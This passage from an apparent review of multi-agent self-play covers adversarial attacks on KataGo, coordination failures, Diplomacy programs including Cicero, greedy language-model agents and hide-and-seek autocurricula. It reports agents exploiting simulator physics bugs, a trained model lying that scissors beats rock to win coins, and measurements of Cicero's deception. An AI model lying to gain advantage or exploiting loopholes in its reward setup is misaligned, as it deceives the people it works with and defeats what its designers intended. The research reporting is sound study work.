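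It is less clear why the program did not cycle between strategies. Its training limits how far one update can change the policy and rewards some randomness, which keeps it from settling on a narrow style. Straka argues that this makes the training method nearly equivalent to one that provably approaches a kind of equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. He also cites a comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, in which elaborate game-theoretic methods did no better than such simple ones over more than 7,000 training runs. Straka and colleagues entered a running average of the network's weights on the ladder. This average beat the newest weights throughout training. The approach resembles fictitious play, but averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies, and no theorem guarantees that it is safer.

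Over two months, a fixed version of the program played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts and placed first in ten consecutive weekly standings. Including some later games, its win-loss record was 189–67 against one of the two top-rated humans and 32–18 against the other. Straka writes that the program has since dropped to second place, as others have built on the published code.

These results show that a league isn't always necessary, but the game is much simpler than StarCraft. The game's rules take about a minute to learn, and each move sends all or half of the units on one square to a neighbouring square. The training covered only the two-player version. The simulator also supports team and free-for-all games, which Straka and colleagues name as the next test of whether simple methods still work outside two-player zero-sum play.

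The simulator was also exact. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked human games in it, with over six million moves, and after every turn the board matched the one that the game's own software produced. No one could test a war simulator this way, because war has no official engine to compare it with.

The main gap in the evidence is that Straka and colleagues report no attempt to train an opponent specifically to beat their program. AlphaStar's tests suggest that ratings can miss weaknesses that such an opponent would exploit. The predecessor of Straka and colleagues' program reached the top 100 with one aggressive style that good defenders knew how to beat.

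### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence of hidden weaknesses comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the open-source Go program. These attackers learned by playing against a fixed version of KataGo, much like a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

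The attackers won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing good Go. In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo connect its stones in a ring and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Researchers call these attacks "cyclic" because of the ring, not because they involve cycles among strategies.

KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet one of the researchers learned the attack and beat the program without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go AIs that the attacking program had never trained against.

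Self-play helps explain how such a gap can survive millions of games. If KataGo misjudges rings, so does its copy, and neither side steers towards a ring or punishes one that appears by chance. Rings then rarely decide a game, so training does little to correct the mistake. An opponent that judges positions differently would be more likely to expose it.

An ordinary competent player would probably beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats all ordinary players. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go programs in the world, yet the spinning top is supposed to be narrow near its tip. The likely explanation is that KataGo is still far from perfect play, even though it is stronger than every human and so sits above the part of the top that humans occupy. Czarnecki and colleagues also noted that reinforcement learning can find weak strategies that happen to beat a particular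 opponent, so it may run into cycles that human players would avoid.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo that had trained to resist the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three more thorough defences:

- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness.
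- They alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, over several rounds.
- They replaced the program's network with one of a different design.

Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The program had learned to handle the examples it had seen, but not that a ring of stones can be captured in general. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for defence, because the programs are extremely strong on average and the setting is narrow.

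AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to find such weaknesses during training but may have missed some. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league.

### When the opponent is a person looking for the gap

Most of the evidence that self-play programs beat humans comes from matches against opponents who had little chance to study them. AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder did not know they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. The Generals.io program's opponents did know, and one of the two best humans played it 256 times and still won only about a quarter of the games. This is somewhat reassuring, but people had also played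 KataGo for years before a training run revealed the ring attack.

An enemy in a war would probably not get millions of practice games against the other side's planning system. That makes the system safer than KataGo, which anyone can download. But the ring attack carried over to Go programs it was not developed on, so an enemy might be able to practise on a similar system instead. KataGo's example also suggests that once somebody has found a trick, a person can learn to carry it out.

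A program can be useful despite its blind spots, since human planners have them too and enemies have often surprised them. But every copy of a program makes the same mistake, while two human staffs will usually make different ones. An enemy who finds a gap can exploit it wherever the program is used, until somebody notices and retrains it. Libratus could repair its strategy overnight, but a state might be defeated before it could repair its program.

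Adding exploiters would help only with weaknesses that the simulator can represent. An exploiter in StarCraft can try any combination of the game's units, but it cannot bribe an opposing player or persuade a neutral one to join in. A human opponent in a real conflict can try both, and a program trained only against legal moves will have had no practice noticing either.

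## Several players and partly shared interests

Self-play reliably finds strong strategies when one player's gain is the other's loss. When players can also gain together, a game may have many incompatible equilibria, as with the lemonade sellers on their ring, and each training run finds only one of them. So a program can do very well with copies of itself but badly with everyone else, however long it trains.

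### Dividing ten

Two players each name a number from 0 to 10 without knowing the other's choice. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose a self-play run settles on 6 for one player and 4 for the other. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would push the total above 10 and a player who asked for less would receive less. Another run of the same program settles on 5 and 5. That is also an equilibrium, as is every other pair that adds up to 10.

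| Players | Demands | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both from run A | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Both from run B | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One from run A, one from run B | 6 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One from run A, one from run B | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |

The player who demands 6 and the player who demands 5 both played perfectly in training, but together they earn nothing because their demands add up to more than 10. More training would not help, since neither has any regret against the partner it trained with. Playing safe does not help either. The other player could always demand all 10, so the most anyone can guarantee is 0.

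The players don't know how much their partners will ask for. Suppose two players divide 10 and get nothing if their requests add up to more than that. If a partner asks for 4 with probability p and for 5 otherwise, asking for 6 earns 6p on average, while asking for 5 always earns 5. Asking for 6 is better only if p is above five sixths. The value of p depends on who the partners are, and a program cannot learn it by playing only copies of itself.

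Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players end up in. A convention is one of several workable ways to play, and it succeeds only if the other players follow it too, as with driving on the left. Researchers test whether a program depends on private conventions through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), for example, describes training each agent five times with different random seeds and then pairing the resulting agents. In the table above, two players from the same run earn 10 between them, while a pair from different runs earns 0 or 9.

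### Cooks and card players

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested self-play agents with human partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points per soup, so their interests are identical and only coordination and skill matter.

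Carroll and colleagues expected trouble because a program that counts on a perfect partner in a game with shared payoffs does worse when the partner errs, whereas in a zero-sum game an opponent's mistakes help a program that prepared for perfect play. In their example, a human mistake raises the program's payoff from an expected 3 to 7 in the competitive game and lowers it from an expected 8 to 1 in the cooperative one.

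The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people on each of five kitchen layouts. For each layout, they trained one network to imitate the players in half of the games and another to imitate those in the other half. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for unfamiliar humans in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. An agent trained with the training partner did far better with the stand-in.

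Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. The agent trained with the imitated partner did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the self-play agents. In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play agent that had learned to use only the top pot waited for a soup from it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped corridor, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into people until the people gave way.

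The imitated partner may have helped just by exposing the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, since agents trained with a whole population of partners had the same trouble. Later work suggests that variety does help if developers design for it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with a deliberately varied set of conventions. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, though narrowly (p = 0.045).

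Training with varied partners can still leave an agent unprepared for people with other preferences if all the partners want only a high score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with such partners added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about what to play. Self-play agents tend to invent codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", whatever that card's colour, which an unfamiliar partner would not guess.

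*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a leading self-play agent scored 23.99 when paired with itself but 20.99 when paired with agents that differed only in their random seed, even though the researchers had picked the version that did best in cross-play. Their method, Other-Play, shuffles arbitrary labels such as colours between partners during training, so that agents cannot build codes on them. In preliminary tests, Other-Play did significantly better with people than the self-play agent did.

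Other-Play removes only some private conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play, where three separately trained agents play together. The paper's own method teaches agents to read hints without relying on any convention. Its basic version scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, but only 13.10 with a network that imitated human players, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play. The imitation network is probably a weak player, which would explain part of the drop. But the result also suggests that separately trained agents can play almost as well together as copies of one agent do and still coordinate poorly with people.

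### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain "supply centres", and a player who controls 18 of these wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Players start with three or four units each, so they need allies to make progress, but only one of them can win. In the full game they negotiate before each turn, while in the "no-press" version they cannot send messages.

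If nobody wins outright, researchers usually give each player a share of the victory in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they hold. A player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each would receive 100/196, or 51%. The shares always add up to 100%, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the others. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

Alliances depend on conventions even when players exchange no messages. Two players attacking a third must settle which of them moves in and which supports, and the support order must name the exact move the partner makes. Either arrangement works, but if both players support, neither attacks.

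Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. On each turn, a network proposes promising orders for every player. DORA looks one turn ahead, computes an approximate equilibrium among these proposals and plays its part in it. The results train the network. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, almost all of them senseless, so DORA finds new candidates by taking combinations that already look good and changing the orders of units near a single location.

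In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 78% overall after an adjustment for luck. Self-play without human data was enough for superhuman results, although an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 86% to 90% of games.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program at a table with six copies of another. The human-based opponent, SearchBot, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

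| Lone player | Other six players | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version of the method that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version of the method that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA easily beat SearchBot, so DORA was not simply a weak player. The two DORA runs are stronger evidence of this. They differed only in the random seed, yet each did badly when it played alone against copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria, and that self-play alone may not lead to superhuman play in this game. Starting from human games led the program to an equilibrium that worked much better among human-like players but no better among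 DORAs. Self-play alone was enough for Pluribus in six-player poker, but the rules there forbid collusion.

### Keeping self-play close to people

Imitation on its own gives a program that fits in but plays weakly, while search on its own gives a strong program that people find hard to work with. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two in a method called piKL. They first trained a network to imitate human players, which gives a human-like policy τ. Each player i in the program's search then chooses a policy π that maximises

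uᵢ(π, other players' policies) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The term uᵢ is the expected payoff. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if π equals τ and grows as π puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from human play. When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff.

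Suppose people choose a usual order 90% of the time, with an expected score of 0.20, and an unusual one 10% of the time, with an expected score of 0.25.

| λ | Probability of the unusual order |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10%, as in human play |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

A small λ therefore lets the program pick the better of two orders that people do use. If people chose the unusual order once in 100,000 times, a λ of 0.01 would still keep its probability at about 0.15%. The program makes the same calculation for the other players, so it predicts that they will act roughly like people. Support orders depend on this prediction because they are useful only if the partner makes the expected move.

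In tests on no-press Diplomacy, search with a λ of 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With a λ of 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human orders. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore seems to make the program stronger against people or human-like programs.

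*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds the penalty into self-play training. Its program, Diplodocus, models the other players as having different values of λ, from close imitators of human play to players who mostly maximise their score, and uses a low λ for its own moves. The human-like policy τ stays fixed throughout training, so the program cannot gradually drift away from it.

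They compared several programs by filling the seven seats at random from a pool. The programs differed in how they used human games.

| Use of human games in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (DORA) | 13% |
| As a starting point only | 15% |
| As a starting point, and to propose orders throughout training | 20% |
| Penalty for departing from human play throughout training (Diplodocus, two versions) | 28% and 29% |

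A human starting point helped little, because later self-play trained most of it away. AlphaStar showed a similar pattern in StarCraft, although there the penalty for departing from human play helped mainly by improving exploration.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program. The humans knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

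| Player | Games | Average score | Rank among the 43 with at least 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| Program trained only to exploit imitated humans | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The tournament shows that Diplodocus plays at an expert level. It does not prove that the program is better than the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, because the standard error was about 4 percentage points for each version. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with. DORA, which was trained by self-play from scratch, scored close to an even share, making it a roughly average participant, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player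 game.

### Did Cicero win by persuasion?

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers other players' intentions partly from their messages, plans its moves, and then generates messages that fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

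These results do not separate the contribution of the messages from that of the moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In every game, four copies were silent and the other three either used Cicero's full language, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

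Language made very little difference. The best condition, messages about moves only, yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France, the easiest power, yielded 2.8 more than playing as Russia, the median power (2.0 to 3.6).

However, all seven players were copies of Cicero. Copies share conventions and can predict each other's moves without talking, just as two players from the same run share a way of dividing ten. The experiment shows that copies of Cicero do not need to talk to each other, but it is weaker evidence of how much Cicero's messages help when it plays with people.

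Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Before negotiating, the human players recorded the orders they planned to give. The researchers used software to extract promised or requested moves from the messages. They counted it as persuasion if a player changed their plan to match another player's request, and as a broken commitment if a player promised a move and did something else. Players also marked messages that they considered lies.

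Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the humans, and people could reliably tell that it was an AI. Its messages were mostly about exchanging moves and did little to build alliances. The software used to measure persuasion misses attempts that do not mention specific moves, such as slowly gaining someone's trust, so it may underestimate how persuasive both Cicero and the humans were. Even so, tactics explain Cicero's success better than persuasion does. Its training made it good at predicting what people would do but much less able to change their minds.

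This weakens the case for Cicero as a model of a self-taught statesman. In Diplomacy, everyone knows the legal moves and what a supply centre is worth, so a player who reads the board and the other players well can win with fairly plain messages. A political leader often has to convince others that an option exists or that an outcome is worth wanting.

### Newer language models at the Diplomacy table

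Researchers have since had language models choose the moves as well. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for the no-press game. It averaged 23.0% against a pool of earlier programs that included Cicero, with search switched off for all of them. Cicero's play depends heavily on search, so this result alone does not show that the language model is the stronger player.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models, without special training, on the full game of Diplomacy, including messages. Each model played France in 20 games against copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, but error rates of 6–14% were common. France is the easiest power to play, so scores would probably be lower with other powers.

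The other players had markedly different attitudes towards the two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points of game score (p = 0.021). With messages, its lead was 0.65 points (p = 0.79). The researchers suggest that o3 played more strongly when it had no negotiated obligations to keep. If so, negotiation can cancel out a tactical advantage, but with 20 games per model the change in the lead could easily be chance. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

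### When everyone learns to be greedy

In the game of dividing ten, every equilibrium without waste is good for at least one player, but in a social dilemma, self-play can settle on an equilibrium that is bad for both. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the game repeats, players can reward cooperation and punish defection, but always defecting is still an equilibrium because neither player gains by cooperating alone.

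Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models by self-play on three such games, with each model rewarded for its own payoff. One of the games, Trust-and-Split, works as follows:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each coin at 1.
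2. Each player sends one message.
3. Both players say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their demands.
4. The game reveals both hands and both demands before the next round, so players can find out about lies.

If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more takes all ten, the average is 50. Over many rounds, both would do better by taking turns, since each will sometimes have the winning hand.

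Models from every family tested became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began with some cooperation, presumably learned from human text and earlier training, and then stopped cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The Diplomacy programs that started from human games also drifted away from human play, but here the drift made the players themselves worse off.

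Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to correct this. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better than expected the player does after it. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage at time t, A¹ₜ, with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where A² is the other player's advantage, γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds have gone well for player 1, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that also help player 2. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt player 2. The result is a kind of reciprocity, similar to tit-for-tat.

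| Pair in Trust-and-Split | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each |
| Two agents trained on the sum of both payoffs | 49.9 each |
| Agent trained on the sum against greedy agent | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy agent | 26.2 and 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of payoffs cooperate best with each other but are easy to exploit. The reciprocal agents gain somewhat less from cooperation in exchange for being harder to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to do as well as possible against a fixed reciprocal agent, it learned to cooperate. When they trained one the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

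The method is still fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. Training also requires the other player's advantages, which depend on that player's payoffs. A developer knows these payoffs in a simulated game but would have to guess them for a real conflict, and a model trained to reciprocate using wrong guesses might reward or punish the wrong actions.

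### How much human data the successes used

DORA beat top players in two-player Diplomacy without using human games, but in the seven-player game, the programs that played best with people all learned from human data. Diplodocus used human games to set its policy τ. Cicero also learned from messages that real players sent on webDiplomacy.net, according to its *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Methods that avoid human data, such as Other-Play, have helped in small games. As of 2022, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, nobody had shown that such methods could compete with humans in large cooperative settings.

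The amount of human data used varied widely. In Overcooked, about eight human games per kitchen were enough to train a useful practice partner, even though it predicted real people rather poorly. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues set aside roughly 630 human games to test how well their programs predicted people, and presumably trained on many times more. The test games alone outnumber the 512 international crises on record since 1918.

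Diplomacy games are also much easier to learn from than crises. Every game starts from the same position under the same rules, so thousands of players have faced nearly the same decisions. Crises rarely share the same parties, weapons or stakes. Language models might partly make up for this, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing about politics and war. But the social-dilemma experiments suggest that ordinary self-play can erase what a model has learned from people, so developers would need a way to preserve it.

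A model of human behaviour also describes how people acted before they encountered the program. Carroll and colleagues point out that their model of a human partner never learned, whereas their human participants adapted within a single game. This adaptation helped in their cooking game because both players wanted to make more soup. But an adversary who works out how a program predicts people will behave has good reason to behave differently.

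## How competition creates new tasks, and why it stalls

An opponent who adapts during training keeps posing new problems, so competition can produce a long series of increasingly hard tasks that nobody had to design. In experiments so far, that series has tended to slow down or stop, for reasons that matter a great deal if the contest is meant to represent a war.

### Each new trick is the other side's next problem

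*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts from a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

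Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, and define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. These challenges arise because each learner's improvement changes the problem the others face. Suppose seekers can catch hiders by running after them, so carrying a ramp would only slow a seeker down. If the hiders learn to build a fort, running stops working and the ramp becomes worth carrying.

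This also helps with exploration. A learner normally has to give up some reward to try something new. In an autocurriculum, it can keep doing whatever seems best and still face unfamiliar situations, because its opponents have changed. Leibo and colleagues hope this might ease what they call the "problem problem", that researchers have to build training environments by hand and can't build enough of them.

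In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) showed that simple rules can produce a wide range of behaviour. They placed simulated bodies, some human-shaped and some four-legged, in four contests that included sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. The competitors learned skills that no reward specified. Wrestlers learned to hold a stable stance and to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when the other charged. Penalty takers learned to feint.

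The agents needed help at the start, because an agent that can't stand almost never wins by chance. For the first 10–15% of training, they also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. When Bansal and colleagues kept these rewards throughout training, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and they lost to wrestlers that had trained mostly on winning.

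### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, along with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

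A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if no seeker could see any hider, and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' rewards were the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They got no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
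|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside |
| About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the fort |
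| Later | Hiders lock every box and ramp before building their fort |

With the standard settings, the agents needed about 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames of simulated play to reach the fourth strategy. During training, a second network estimated how well each situation would turn out, and it could see the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to what the agents could see, the agents never got past using ramps with the same amount of computation.

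Agents could ride boxes, or "box surf", only because the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. Agents found other loopholes too. Some hiders ran out of the arena shielded by boxes, and some agents exploited errors in the simulated physics. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, and walled them in.

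Baker and colleagues then tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything more general. They trained the networks further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these networks with ones that started from scratch and ones previously rewarded for reaching rarely seen situations.

| Test | Result for the hide-and-seek networks |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
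| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Place boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both others |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the networks rewarded for exploring |

The shelter result is surprising, since the agents had already played hundreds of millions of games in which they built shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks reused some of their ways of perceiving the arena but couldn't reuse whole skills, which were too closely tied to the original game. Tests of networks saved at different points in training support this. Later networks did better at the memory tasks, but at the building tasks, a network from before any tool use did about as well as the rest. Bansal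 and colleagues report a more encouraging case. In the weakest simulated wind, their sumo wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. Both agents, however, had the same body in the same simulated physics.

### Why the sequence stops

Some games stop producing new tasks because both sides have learned to play them well. Once the players reach an equilibrium, neither has a reason to change strategy in a way that would pose a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues expect competition to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies. Chess and Go have so many that AlphaZero was still changing the chess openings it played most late in training. Reaching equilibrium is the goal for a poker program, and is a problem only if self-play is meant to keep developing new skills. Language models that play word games against themselves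 can also stall, which researchers call an "evolution impasse".

Training can also stall if one side always wins, because when every action leads to a loss, none stands out as worth reinforcing. Bansal and colleagues trained four-legged agents to race past each other. When the agents trained against the latest version of their opponent, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

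The best range of past opponents to train against depended on the game. In sumo with human-shaped bodies, agents trained on opponents from the second half of the training history won 63% of their matches against agents trained in other ways, while those trained on the latest opponent won 25%. With four-legged bodies, sampling opponents from the whole history worked best. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained four-legged body is a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained human-shaped one falls over.

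Agents can also cycle through old strategies. The usual remedy, as in AlphaStar's league, is to keep training against old opponents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a game between computer programs and found 77% fewer three-program cycles when each new program had to compete with all earlier programs instead of only the latest one.

This remedy gradually slows learning. The newest opponent makes up half the opposition in the second round of training but only 10% in the tenth, so each new opponent changes the task less than the one before, as in fictitious play.

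Finally, the environment may have nothing more to offer. Baker and colleagues simplified their arena step by step and counted how many of the six strategies still appeared:

| Arena | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|
| 1–3 agents per team, 3–9 boxes, random walls | 6 |
| 1 agent per team, 7 boxes of fixed shape, random walls | 6 |
| 1–3 agents per team, 3–9 boxes, no walls | 4 |
| 1 agent per team, 3–9 boxes, no walls | 2 |
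| 1 agent per team, 7 boxes of fixed shape, fixed starting positions, no walls | 2 |

The learning method and the reward stayed the same, so the number of strategies depended on what the arena contained. *Neural MMO* (2019), which presents a simulated world for large numbers of agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". It compares this to jungles producing more biodiversity than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountains. Baker and colleagues likewise say the range of strategies in their game is bounded, and they doubt that agents would get beyond the sixth strategy.

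However, the researchers had earlier expected ramp defence to be the last strategy, but box surfing appeared about 270 million games later. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that agents have nothing left to learn from a game, and developers with a smaller budget would have stopped before then.

### Changing the world as well as the opponents

If the environment limits what agents can learn, designers can change it during training, but the difficulty has to suit the agents' current skill. In the penalty game, Bansal and colleagues found that kickers trained with the ball always in the same place could score only from there, while those who faced widely varied positions from the beginning never learned to kick. Gradually increasing the variation solved both problems. Hide-and-seek agents were similarly sensitive to their environment. When food kept reappearing at random within a central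 area, hiders learned to build a fort large enough to cover that area. When the area was slightly larger, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) automated the choice of environments. POET creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. A walker's solution to one course can be a stepping stone to a harder one, so POET does not need a fixed order of lessons. "Open-ended" here refers to the hope that such a process could keep producing new and more complex abilities without limit, but the experiment used only a two-dimensional course. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original did not fully resolve the field's long-standing difficulty of balancing creativity with optimisation.

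DeepMind's XLand varied the games too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a three-dimensional space of automatically generated worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained several generations of agents, each of which first learned from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents did reasonably well on a broad set of tasks they had not trained on, and failed completely only on a small share that people can't do either. This is the strongest evidence here that varied competition can produce general ability. But the test tasks came from the same space as the training tasks, so the result gives little evidence of how the agents would do on problems of a different kind.

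### Competing programs written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to escape stalls by having language models write the competing strategies as computer code. A conventional network changes a little with each update, so it may never get from one good strategy to a very different one. A language model can propose a different approach directly, because its training data describes many.

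*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested this on a chase between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower, more agile target. After each contest, the model saw both programs and the result, and wrote a new program. One method kept a single program per side and tried to improve it. A second kept every program that seemed new, however badly it played. A third kept a program if it was new or if it beat the most similar one in the collection. Each method produced 250 programs per side.

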